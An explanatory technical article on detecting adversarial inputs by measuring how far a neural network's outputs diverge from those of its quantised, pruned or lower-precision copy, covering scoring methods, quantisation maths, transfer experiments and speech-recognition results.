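# Detecting adversarial inputs by comparing a neural network with its compressed version

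## What the detector does and the terms it needs

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each possible answer. Engineers often compress such a network to fit on a phone or a small sensor by storing its numbers with fewer digits or deleting some of them. The original network (the full model) and the smaller version (the compressed copy) give the same answer on most ordinary inputs. Attackers can alter an input so that the full model gets it wrong, but some of these alterations don't work on the copy. A detector can therefore run every input through both networks, measure how much their outputs differ, and raise an alarm when the difference is unusually large.

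Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system must classify a photograph of a cat as cat, dog or fox. The full model returns 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox. The compressed copy, given the same photograph, returns 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. The detector reduces the two lists to one number, the divergence score, here by adding up the absolute differences: 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. The operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.50, so the photograph passes and the system returns the full model's answer. Now an attacker adjusts the pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, until the full model returns 0.81 for dog, 0.15 for cat and 0.04 for fox. The copy still gives cat the highest value, with 0.55 against 0.38 for dog and 0.07 for fox. The divergence score is now 0.86, which is above the threshold, so the system flags the photograph.

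The simplest divergence score is label mismatch, which is 1 if the two networks give different top answers and 0 if they give the same one. It would also have caught the altered cat, but it doesn't measure how far apart the two outputs are. If the copy had returned 0.48 for dog and 0.46 for cat, the mismatch would have been 0 even though the outputs were far apart. The margin is the full model's score for its top class minus its score for the runner-up. It was 0.50 on the untouched photograph and 0.66 on the altered one, so checking only the full model's confidence would not have caught the alteration.

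The threshold comes from clean inputs, which nobody has tampered with. Before deployment, the operator runs a collection of them (the calibration set) through both networks and records the distribution of their divergence scores as the statistical baseline. A later input looks suspicious if its score would be unusual for that distribution. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025) build a detector along these lines in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, and much of its appeal for them is that it needs no prior knowledge of the attack. After an alarm, the system can refuse to answer or hand the input to a person, depending on the application. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, mention an autonomous drone that returns to its base and an online service that identifies the client behind the input.

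### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed on purpose, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Xu and colleagues require that the model g give the changed input x′ a different label from the original x (g(x′) ≠ g(x)), while the distance Δ between the two inputs stays within a small limit ε (Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε). In a targeted attack, the wrong label must be a specific one chosen by the attacker.

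*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the classic adversarial example. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small for any viewer to see, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Each pixel value changed by at most 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

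Goodfellow and colleagues found the change with the fast gradient sign method, η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)). Here J is the cost, which measures how wrong the network with weights θ is about input x and its true label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the error. The method moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. These small changes add up to a shift of εmn in a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so with ε = 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the sum moves by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects cancel out on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks behave enough like weighted sums for the attack to work.

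An adversarial input made for one model often fools others too, even models with a different design or different training data. This is called transfer, and it is the main worry for a detector of this kind. If the altered cat image fools both the full model and the compressed copy in the same way, their outputs agree and the detector misses the attack.

The definition of "adversarial" varies between papers, which affects their figures. A photograph that the model misclassifies without anyone's interference is still a clean input as defined above, so an alarm on it is a false alarm. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) instead count any misclassified input as adversarial.

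### Three ways to make the copy

Engineers compress neural networks to fit them on hardware with limited memory. A network may have millions of weights (the numbers it learned in training), while Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, cite a common microcontroller family with at most 384 kilobytes of working memory and 2 megabytes of storage.

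Quantisation means storing or computing those numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 32. With n bits there are 2ⁿ available values, and every weight has to move to the nearest one. One rule that Bernhard and colleagues use, for a number x between 0 and 1, is

Q(x, n) = round((2ⁿ − 1)·x) / (2ⁿ − 1).

With 2 bits, the grid has four points: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A weight of 0.58 gives 3 × 0.58 = 1.74, which rounds to 2, so the stored weight is 2/3. The table shows the rule applied to four weights, and the weighted sum of the inputs 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 for each row of weights.

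| Precision | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.120 | 0.400 | 0.580 | 0.910 | 0.536 |
| 8 bits | 0.122 | 0.400 | 0.580 | 0.910 | 0.537 |
| 4 bits | 0.133 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.933 | 0.553 |
| 2 bits | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.433 |

Rounding to 8 bits barely changes the sum, while rounding to 2 bits puts it off by almost a fifth. Weights outside the range 0 to 1 are rounded the same way, but they need rescaling before and after.

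Anyone building a detector has to decide what to quantise and when. An engineer can quantise only the weights, or also the activations, which are the intermediate values passed from layer to layer. Quantisation can come after training, as when a conversion tool turns a finished network into an 8-bit one, or during training, in which case the low-bit network learns its own weights and can differ from the full model by much more than rounding. Bernhard and colleagues used networks quantised during training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their full-precision network classified 89% of the test images correctly, and versions with 2, 3 or 4 bits for weights and activations classified 87 or 88% correctly. Networks with similar accuracy can still disagree on individual images, because they can make their mistakes on different ones.

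Pruning removes weights or whole neurons. A common rule discards every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 removes the first weight in the table and lowers the sum from 0.536 to 0.440. *Generated Images Are Easier to Forget* (2026) applies this rule and compares the original network with the pruned one to spot AI-generated pictures, a related use of the same signal.

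Lower floating-point precision is the mildest of the three. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. FP32, the 32-bit format, has plenty of room for both. FP16 uses 16 bits, with fewer digits and a narrower range. BF16 also uses 16 bits but keeps roughly the range of FP32 by storing fewer digits than FP16. The number 0.1 becomes about 0.09998 in FP16 and 0.1001 in BF16. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, point out that switching precision requires no retraining and no second set of weights. They add that models rarely run in a single format. For example, hardware may multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits, so a copy labeled "FP16" may not do all its arithmetic in 16 bits.

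A mild change of this kind may never show up on ordinary data. *TensorFuzz* (2018) compared a 32-bit classifier of handwritten digits with a version whose weights and activations were all cut to 16 bits. The two never disagreed on the standard test images. A fuzzer, a program that keeps mutating inputs in search of a failure, then produced disagreements for 70% of the examples it was tried on. This figure is not a detection rate, because the fuzzer was searching for inputs on which the two versions disagreed. It does show that two versions can agree on a whole test set and still disagree on inputs close to it.

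### Counting the errors

A detector can fail by flagging a clean input or by passing an adversarial one. Imagine a trial with 1,000 clean and 100 adversarial inputs:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Adversarial inputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that trigger an alarm, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that trigger one, here 80%. Unlike these two rates, the share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common attacks are. In this trial, 80 of the 130 alarms are genuine. With 100,000 clean inputs and the same 100 attacks, the detector would raise about 5,000 false alarms and 80 genuine ones.

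Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs. Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which describes a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input has a higher divergence score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

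If the score is label mismatch, we can calculate the trial's AUROC by hand. The 1,000 clean and 100 adversarial inputs form 100,000 pairs of one clean and one adversarial input. In 80 × 950 = 76,000 of these pairs, the adversarial input scores 1 and the clean one scores 0. Both score 1 in 4,000 pairs and both score 0 in 19,000, which makes 23,000 ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (76,000 + 11,500) / 100,000 = 0.875.

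A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 may still miss most attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, because AUROC averages performance over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would tolerate. Xu and colleagues report detection rates at a false-positive rate of around 5%, while Pizarro and colleagues report AUROC, so their results cannot be ranked against each other.

### What the attacker knows

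Every detection rate holds for a particular attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by how much the attacker knows. White-box attackers know the whole system, black-box attackers know little or nothing about its internals, and grey-box attackers fall in between. For a detector with two networks, specifying which parts of the system the attacker can see is more useful.

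Some attackers know only the full model. They may have its weights, for instance because the developer published them, which lets them compute the gradients used in the panda example. They do not know that the detector compares the model's answers with those of a compressed copy, so they do not try to fool the copy as well. Any transfer to the copy is accidental, which makes this the easiest case for the detector.

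Other attackers can only query the system, sending inputs and observing labels or confidence scores. NIST considers these black-box attacks the most practical kind, since they need only the ordinary interface. If the system visibly refuses flagged inputs, an attacker also learns a little about the detection threshold from each refusal, and a patient one can search for an input that is both misclassified and unflagged without learning how the detector works. But as Xu and colleagues note, an operator who can detect failed attempts may notice the attack before it succeeds.

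The strongest attacker also knows the detector, including the compressed copy and the score. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack, and its natural aim is to find a single change to the input that makes both networks give the same wrong answer. When Pizarro and colleagues optimised their attacks against all three of their precision formats at once, every attack succeeded.

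The term "white-box" doesn't always distinguish these cases. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas use it for attacks computed on the exact classifier being protected. They test standard attacks of this type, none of which also targets the second network, so their near-perfect detection rates apply to attackers who know only the full model. Under NIST's definition, a white-box attacker would also know about the defence.

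### Where the idea came from

The method grew out of a broader practice of comparing a model with a slightly different version of the same computation. In 2017 Xu and colleagues compared a model's predictions on an input and on a simplified version of it, such as one with fewer colour levels (feature squeezing). In 2018 Wang and colleagues instead made many small random changes to the network and counted how often the label changed (model mutation testing). Comparison across numerical precisions followed in 2019, when Bernhard and colleagues combined the predictions of a full-precision image classifier and four quantised versions by vote, withholding an answer when too few agreed. In 2026 Pizarro and colleagues applied the idea to speech recognition by running each model in FP32, FP16 and BF16 and measuring how far the transcripts differed (precision-varying prediction).

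Few studies have directly tested one full model against one quantised copy. The 2019 experiment is the nearest, but it used a vote among five separately trained networks and gave no answer for about 13% of clean test images. Pizarro and colleagues changed the arithmetic and kept the weights. The mutants of Wang and colleagues are no smaller than the original network and need no less computation. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas come closest to the full procedure, with a baseline recorded before deployment and a threshold on the disagreement between two networks. In their work, however, "compressed" refers to the images. The second network has ordinary precision and is retrained on images compressed with JPEG2000. These results are a guide to what might happen with a single 8-bit copy of an existing network, but the error rates still need to be measured on that network and its copy.

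## Why compression changes some predictions and leaves others alone

Rounding a network's weights to 8 bits changes almost all of them, but the network's answer stays the same on most inputs. A classifier picks the class with the highest score. Compression changes all the scores slightly, so the answer changes only if the top two scores were already close. Whether the full and compressed models give different answers on an input therefore depends largely on its margin, the gap between those two scores.

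### How far rounding moves the margin

Most classifiers compute an unbounded score for each class, called a logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The derivation is simpler with logits, so the margin m(x) here is the top logit minus the runner-up's. This margin can exceed 1, and when it is 5, the top class is about 148 times as probable as the runner-up (e⁵ ≈ 148).

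Let w be the list of all the weights and δ the list of changes that compression makes to them. If the changes are small, the margin moves by about

m(x; w + δ) − m(x; w) ≈ ∇_w m(x) · δ.

The gradient ∇_w m(x) gives how much the margin changes per unit change in each weight. Multiplying each entry by the change in that weight and adding the results gives the total shift in the margin. The runner-up overtakes if this shift is negative and larger in size than m(x).

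With rounding, we can estimate how large the shift will be. If the grid values are a distance q apart, each weight moves by at most q/2 in either direction. Suppose that the errors spread evenly over this range and are independent of each other. Each then has a variance of q²/12, and the standard deviation of the shift is

s(x) = (q/√12) · ‖∇_w m(x)‖,

where ‖∇_w m(x)‖ is the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The sum of many small independent errors roughly follows a normal distribution, so

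P(flip) ≈ Φ(−m(x)/s(x)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A finished copy isn't random, of course, and gives the same answer every time. The probability is better read as a share: of many inputs with the same m and s, about this share would get a different answer from the copy.

We can check the formula on the four-weight example from the previous section. If we treat its weighted sum as a margin, the gradient is the list of inputs (0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2), with a length of 0.97. The formula predicts typical shifts of 0.001 at 8 bits, 0.019 at 4 bits and 0.093 at 2 bits. The actual shifts were 0.001, 0.017 and −0.103. The margin was 0.536, so even 2-bit rounding would not have changed the answer.

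The table shows three inputs for a network and a copy with s = 0.2. The last column gives an upper limit that doesn't rely on the normal distribution.

| Margin m | Top probability if there are two classes | Estimated flip probability | Upper limit s²/(2m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 31% | no limit (above 100%) |
| 0.3 | 57% | 7% | 22% |
| 5 | 99.3% | practically 0 | 0.08% |

The upper limit adapts a theorem about linear classifiers from *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016) to a single input and to rounding only the weights. Like the estimate, the limit rises with the step size and falls as the input gets further from the decision boundary, where two classes tie.

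Engineers who design low-precision hardware try to keep such flips rare. *Per-Tensor Fixed-Point Quantization of the Back-Propagation Algorithm* (2018) defines the mismatch probability as the probability that a floating-point network and its fixed-point version give different labels, and looks for the lowest precision that keeps this probability under a limit. On clean inputs, the mismatch probability is also the false-positive rate of a detector that flags an input whenever the two labels differ. A well-made copy therefore causes few false alarms, but for the same reason it gives the same label as the full model on many attacks, which the detector then misses.

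### Where the estimate breaks down

The estimate assumes small steps. Going from 8 bits to 4 over the same range makes the steps 17 times larger, which would raise s from 0.2 to 3.4 and the flip probability at a margin of 5 to about 7%. But at that step size, many small weights round to zero and the gradient at the original weights no longer predicts the shift well. Pruning also needs a different calculation, because it changes each removed weight by its full value instead of by a rounding error. If the engineer retrains the network after compressing it, δ also includes the changes from retraining.

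Whether the errors are independent matters even more, because independent errors mostly cancel out. If a million equally important weights had errors that all pushed the margin the same way, the margin would shift about a thousand times as far as it would with independent errors of the same typical size. Clipping is a common cause of errors that don't cancel, because it lowers every number above the largest value a low-bit format can store to that value.

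The formula leaves out the errors from quantising activations, which arise in every layer and depend on the input. In *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, a study of privacy attacks, Liu and Zhu (2026) estimated how much information a palmprint classifier's predictions carried about its inputs. The estimate hardly changed at 8 or 6 bits. At 4 bits it fell by 14% when they quantised only the weights and by 30% when they quantised the activations as well.

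Liu and Zhu also prove a result that holds for any kind of compression, because it is based on the change in the outputs. Let M be the full model's probability margin, and r the largest change in any class's probability. The label can flip only if M ≤ 2r, since in the worst case the top class loses r and the runner-up gains r. For the untouched cat photograph in the previous section, M was 0.50 and r was 0.04, so a flip was impossible. For the altered photograph, M was 0.66 and r was 0.43, so the flip that occurred was possible.

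Averaged over many inputs, this becomes

P(flip) ≤ P(M ≤ 2t) + (average r)/t for any t > 0.

Suppose 2% of clean inputs have a probability gap of at most 0.10 and the average r is 0.001. With t = 0.05, at most 2% + 2% = 4% of labels can flip. An operator can measure both quantities on the calibration set. Predicting r from the bit width alone is much harder. Liu and Zhu's bound for this multiplies each layer's error by the most that the later layers could magnify it, and in a deep network the result can easily be too large to be useful.

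Worst-case calculations often underestimate how much error a prediction can tolerate. *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) calculates that a classifier with at least 60% confidence in its answer can tolerate an error of about 0.0165 in each raw score. But at 60% confidence, the top raw score exceeds every other by at least ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so each score could move by up to 0.2 without changing the label.

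### Attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that go further

An attack must move the input across the full model's decision boundary. If it stops just past the boundary, the wrong class leads only slightly, and a small shift in the scores can restore the right answer in the compressed copy. With s = 0.2 and a lead of 0.1, this would happen about 31% of the time. If the attack continues until the lead is 5, rounding will almost never reverse it.

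Some attacks are designed to stop early. DeepFool repeatedly moves the input toward the nearest boundary to find a very small change that alters the prediction. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the setting κ determines how far a wrong class's raw score must exceed the right one's. At κ = 0, the attack stops at the boundary. Bernhard and colleagues tried κ values from 5 to 25 when they wanted their adversarial images to work on other networks. An attacker can therefore get a larger margin by changing the image a little more, without knowing anything about the compressed copy.

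A clean input close to a boundary has the same small margin as an adversarial input that barely crosses it, so the detector can flag both. The two could still differ in s(x), for instance if the margin tends to be more sensitive to the weights on adversarial inputs. The formula doesn't determine whether they do, so this has to be measured on the network in question.

### Early experiments on transfer

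Several research groups have measured how often attacks transfer from full models to compressed ones, mostly to find out whether compression makes a network safer.

Bernhard and colleagues made adversarial images using their full-precision CIFAR-10 network and ran them through versions of it that used 1 to 4 bits for weights and activations. The table shows the percentage of these images that each network classified correctly. A low figure for a quantised network means the attack transferred.

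| Attack on the full-precision network | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 12 | 58 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| BIM (the same method in many small steps) | 7 | 64 | 32 | 38 | 26 |
| SPSA (estimates the gradient from outputs) | 0 | 64 | 28 | 38 | 23 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ tuned for transfer | 3 (at κ = 0) | 64 | 38 | 41 | 32 |
| ZOO (a gradient-free Carlini-Wagner attack, κ = 0) | 0 | 77 | 84 | 76 | 83 |

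The ZOO attack stops at the decision boundary, and its adversarial images hardly affected the quantised networks, which classified 87 or 88% of clean images correctly at 2 to 4 bits. The other attacks transferred much better. This fits the margin argument, although ZOO also searches differently from the others.

The accuracy figures also give a minimum for label mismatch. If the 4-bit network is right on 83% of the ZOO images and the full-precision network on none, the two must disagree on at least 83%. For BIM, the minimum is only 26 − 7 = 19%. The actual mismatch could be higher, because the networks can also give different wrong answers.

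Bernhard and colleagues offer two explanations for the failed transfers. Quantisation can map a clean value and its altered version to the same value, which erases the effect of the attack. The networks' gradients also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so the most damaging change for one network was not the most damaging for another. Quantised activations seem to account for much of the difference at 1 bit. With only the weights at 1 bit, the network classified 28% of the BIM images correctly, compared with 64% when the activations were also at 1 bit.

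However, these networks were trained separately, and separate training can block transfer even without compression. In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020) trained the same small digit classifier twice from different random starting weights. Only 7% of the DeepFool images made on one network also fooled the other. For a CIFAR-10 network, the figure was 60%. Some of the disagreement that Bernhard and colleagues measured may therefore come from training each network afresh, and a copy made by rounding the finished weights would not show that part.

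Zhao and colleagues' main experiments are closer to the detector because they compressed a finished network and then retrained it. They used the same two designs, with 431,000 and 1.3 million parameters, and three attacks chosen partly because they transfer poorly. Above 8 bits, the attacks' success stayed nearly constant. At 4 bits, most attacks made on the full model became somewhat less effective. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to clipping, because their 4-bit format kept only one bit for the whole-number part of each value. Losing fractional digits made little difference until very few were left.

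Attacks also transferred well to lightly pruned copies of the network, and slightly less well to copies pruned close to the point where accuracy starts to fall. Heavier pruning changed the network more but also lowered its accuracy on clean images, so a detector using such a copy would raise more false alarms.

In *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022) trained four common image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then used a standard tool to convert them to 8 bits, which is the kind of copy most people would try first. Their attack, projected gradient descent, took ten steps and could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. Quantisation had almost no effect on how many of the transferred images the networks classified correctly. A label-mismatch detector using this 8-bit copy would probably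 have missed most of these attacks, though a finer score might have picked up differences that accuracy doesn't show.

In the same study, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also tried to make a copy that fails differently from the original. They removed the weights that contributed most to the error on adversarial images, rather than the least important weights, and then retrained the network briefly. Across all four designs, the copies that still worked on clean images also resisted the transferred attacks, with accuracy never far below their accuracy on clean images. A detector needs a copy that behaves this way, but both the pruning and the test used adversarial images made from the training photographs, so the result may not carry over to new photographs.

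### Error amplification

*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) showed why rounding inside a network often amplifies small adversarial changes, even though it removes other small differences.

The 2-bit grid from the previous section has steps of 1/3. If an attack moves an activation from 0.42 to 0.46, both values round to 1/3 and the change disappears. If it moves the activation from 0.48 to 0.52, the values round to 1/3 and 2/3, so a change of 0.04 grows to 0.33. Larger changes cross a rounding threshold more often.

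Lin and colleagues compared the first-layer activations for clean and altered versions of 128 CIFAR-10 images, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the relative difference between the clean and altered activations when the attack changed pixels by only a few levels out of 255, and increased it when the changes exceeded 3 levels. Deeper layers can magnify the difference before the next rounding, which Lin and colleagues call the error amplification effect. If each of ten layers magnified it by a factor of 1.5, it would end up about 58 times larger.

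In these tests, a 5-bit network classified 94.7% of clean images correctly, almost the same as the full-precision network's 94.8%. Under a fast gradient sign attack of 8 levels, however, accuracy was 39.3% at full precision, 30.2% at 5 bits and 19.0% at 4 bits. Adversarial images made on a separately trained network produced the same trend, so the weakness wasn't limited to attacks designed for the quantised network.

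This complicates the choice of copy. A copy that is easier to fool than the full model is a poor check on it if both make the same mistake, but the detector can still work if the amplified errors lead the copy to a different one. Lin and colleagues report accuracy and not which wrong labels the networks gave, so their figures don't show which outcome is more common. They also found that they could remedy the problem by training the network so that no layer magnifies differences much. Their best 5-bit network trained this way got 51.8% of the attacked images right, compared with 49.1% for its full-precision counterpart. They proposed it as a more robust classifier rather than as part of a detector.

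The effect of compression can also depend on how the original network was trained. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks lose more from quantisation than ordinary ones. Comparing such a network with its compressed copy may therefore produce larger divergence scores on clean inputs too.

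### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, studied adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns covering a small part of an image. They made the patches on 32-bit networks and applied them to quantised ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the patches fooled two 32-bit vision transformers 84 to 94% of the time. Converting the trained networks to 8 bits reduced the rate to between 59 and 65%.

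Success fell by 25 to 30 percentage points in every combination of network, patch method and conversion setting, so at least a quarter of the patched images must have fooled the full model but not the copy. That is more than the 2022 results would suggest for an 8-bit copy, but those results came from different attacks and network designs. Network design can have a large effect by itself, so a builder can't predict the signal from the number of bits alone. In Guesmi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, one patch method succeeded 84.4% of the time on a full-precision ResNet-56 and 82.4% on its 8-bit version. On VGG-16, another standard image classifier, the same method's success rate fell from 95.8% to 41.8%.

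Fewer bits reduced transfer further but didn't stop it. In the ImageNet tests, the patches fooled 2-bit networks 50 to 66% of the time, although the abstract gives a success rate above 70% at 2 bits.

An attack can transfer between networks that aren't close copies of each other. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, made adversarial images on imitation networks whose answers matched those of their 8-bit targets only 82 to 84% of the time. On CIFAR-10, these images reduced the target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. A copy made by rounding would normally agree with its original more often than these imitations did with their targets, so there is little reason to expect a strong attack on the original to fail on the copy.

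### When the signal disappears and when it is strongest

If 90% of successful attacks produce the same wrong label on both networks, label mismatch can catch at most the remaining 10%. A graded score may catch more, but only if the probabilities still differ by more than they do on clean inputs. Large margins shrink that difference. Suppose there are two classes, and the wrong one's raw score leads by 5 in the full model and by 4.6 in the compressed copy. This shift of 0.4 lowers the wrong class's probability by only 0.3 percentage points, from 99.3% to 99.0%. If the lead in the full model were 0.2, the same shift would lower the probability from 55% to 45% and flip the label.

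The signal is strongest when an input fools one network but not the other, because the two outputs then favour different classes. Attackers can create such inputs deliberately. *A Tale of Two Models* (2022) describes an attack that makes a quantised or pruned model fail while the original still answers correctly. This suits an attacker who targets a compressed model on a phone and wants the original to show nothing wrong. If a detector compares the two models, however, the attack would maximise the difference that the detector measures.

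## Comparing with one quantised or low-precision copy

To build a detector with one compressed copy, the operator makes the copy, checks it on clean inputs, runs both models on each new input, and turns the two outputs into a divergence score. The operator can then set a threshold.

### Building the detector

The quickest way to make a copy is to round the trained weights. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, do this for two small language models. They split each row of weights into groups, usually of 128, and round each group to its own grid of evenly spaced values. With b bits, the step between values is (max − min)/(2ᵇ − 1), where min and max are the group's smallest and largest weights. If the weights in a group run from −0.2 to 0.4, 4 bits give a step of 0.04, and a weight of 0.13 becomes 0.12. If the group also contains a weight of 3.0, the step grows to 0.21 and the 0.13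 becomes 0.23. Smaller groups limit the effect of such outliers but take more memory, because each group also has to store its step and lowest value at 16 bits each. A 4-bit copy needs 4.25 bits per weight with groups of 128 and 5 bits with groups of 32.

The next step is to measure the copy's accuracy on clean inputs and how often it disagrees with the original. Accuracy is enough to expose a broken copy, but predicting false alarms requires the disagreement rate, which is the false-positive rate of label mismatch. Khan and T ran their smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 16-bit original got 49.6% right and the 8-bit copy 49.5%, yet the two gave different answers to 5.0% of the questions. A 6-bit copy got 49.8% right and disagreed with the 8-bit one on 15.8%. These questions were hard for such a small model, so many of its margins were probably small. An accurate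 image classifier should therefore disagree with its copy less often.

Both models must then receive exactly the same input, after the same resizing or other preparation. With language models, comparing next-word probabilities is better than comparing two generated texts, because random sampling can produce different texts even from identical models. The second run also takes time and memory. Khan and T estimate this overhead from the amount of weight data that the hardware has to read, which their 6-bit copy increases by 76% compared with running the 8-bit model alone.

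### Divergence scores

Label mismatch needs only the two models' top answers, but the other scores also need their probabilities. Let p be the full model's list of probabilities for an input, and let q be the copy's.

The L1 distance is the score from the cat example in the first section:

L1(p, q) = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The distance between the two lists of class probabilities is 0 if they are identical. It has a maximum of 2, reached when no class has a non-zero probability in both lists, for example when the full model assigns probability 1 to "cat" and the copy assigns probability 1 to "dog".

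The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities as ratios:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

KL divergence is also 0 for identical lists, but it has no upper limit. It becomes very large if a class has a high probability in the full model but almost none in the copy. Swapping p and q usually changes the result, so the builder has to use the same order for the calibration set and later inputs. A small minimum value for each qᵢ avoids division by zero. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas use KL divergence less directly. For each of their two networks, they measure how far an input's outputs lie from the typical outputs of each class, then compare the two sets of distances.

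These scores can differ on which of two inputs is more suspicious. The table shows two made-up inputs, each with three possible answers. The last row is the total probability that the copy gives to answers other than the full model's, a score that Khan and T also tested.

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Compressed copy | 0.42, 0.52, 0.06 | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 |
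| Label mismatch | 1 | 0 |
| L1 distance | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| KL divergence | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 1 − copy's probability for the full model's answer | 0.58 | 0.30 |

On the first input, the probabilities changed only slightly, but the top two labels were close enough to swap places. On the second, the top label's probability fell by 0.28, but it was still the most likely by a wide margin. Checking for a label mismatch therefore flags only the first input, while an L1 threshold of 0.50 flags only the second.

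Label mismatch suits attacks that barely cross the decision boundary, while L1 distance can also catch a confident attack that keeps its wrong label on the copy but loses much of its lead. L1 distance rarely misses a label change when the full model was confident. For another class to overtake the top one, their two probabilities must together shift by at least the gap between them, so the L1 distance is at least as large as the full model's probability margin whenever the labels differ. With a threshold of 0.50, L1 distance can miss a label change only if the margin was 0.50 or less, as with the first input, whose margin was 0.15. A detector could raise an alarm if either score is high, but it would then raise the false alarms of both.

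A builder with access to the inside of the network can compare the activations as well. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *RN-F*, define a residual for each layer ℓ:

r_ℓ(x) = (1/d_ℓ) · Σᵢ |h_ℓ,ᵢ(x) − ĥ_ℓ,ᵢ(x)|.

Let h_ℓ(x) be the list of layer ℓ's d_ℓ activations in the full model and ĥ_ℓ(x) the same list in the copy. The layer's residual is the mean absolute difference between the two lists. For example, if the activations are 0.20, 1.10, 0.00 and 0.70 in the full model and 0.25, 1.00, 0.00 and 0.75 in the copy, the residual is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.05)/4 = 0.05. The residual can reveal a difference that has disappeared by the time the network gives its answer. However, layers with large activations tend to have large residuals, so each layer needs its own baseline. The two models must also have matching layers, which rules out copies with whole neurons removed unless the builder keeps track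 of which ones remain.

### Speech recognition in three number formats

Pizarro and colleagues ran the fullest test of low-precision copies as detectors, using a speech-recognition method called precision-varying prediction. The method transcribes each recording at FP32, FP16 and BF16 precision and compares the transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the number of words in the transcript taken as the reference. The divergence score is the average over the three pairs. If FP32 and FP16 both return "open the front door" and BF16 returns "over the front door", the three rates are 0, 1/4 and 1/4, and the score is about 0.17. The detector flags a recording if its score is improbable under a normal distribution fitted to the scores of clean recordings.

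Pizarro and colleagues tested four speech recognition designs on read English speech: a CTC model, which labels short slices of audio; a seq2seq model, which generates text step by step with a recurrent network; a Transformer; and OpenAI's Whisper. They used two attacks meant to make the model produce a sentence of the attacker's choice, and altered 100 recordings with each. The first was a Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to speech. The second, the psychoacoustic attack, also keeps the added noise below the threshold of human hearing.

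Their robustness results also show what a detector with a single low-precision copy would catch. Every attack made in FP32 on the FP32-trained models produced exactly the chosen sentence when the model ran in FP32, so any other transcript from an FP16 or BF16 copy is a mismatch with the full model. The middle columns of the table give the percentage of attacks with such a mismatch, and the last column gives the AUROC of the full method with all three formats and both attacks.

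| Model trained in FP32 | Carlini-Wagner, FP16 copy | Carlini-Wagner, BF16 copy | Psychoacoustic, FP16 copy | Psychoacoustic, BF16 copy | AUROC, three formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 28 | 83 | 36 | 84 | 0.92 |
| seq2seq | 48 | 77 | 58 | 79 | 0.91 |
| Transformer | 35 | 57 | 7 | 29 | 0.75 |
| Whisper | 72 | 61 | 52 | 29 | 0.86 |

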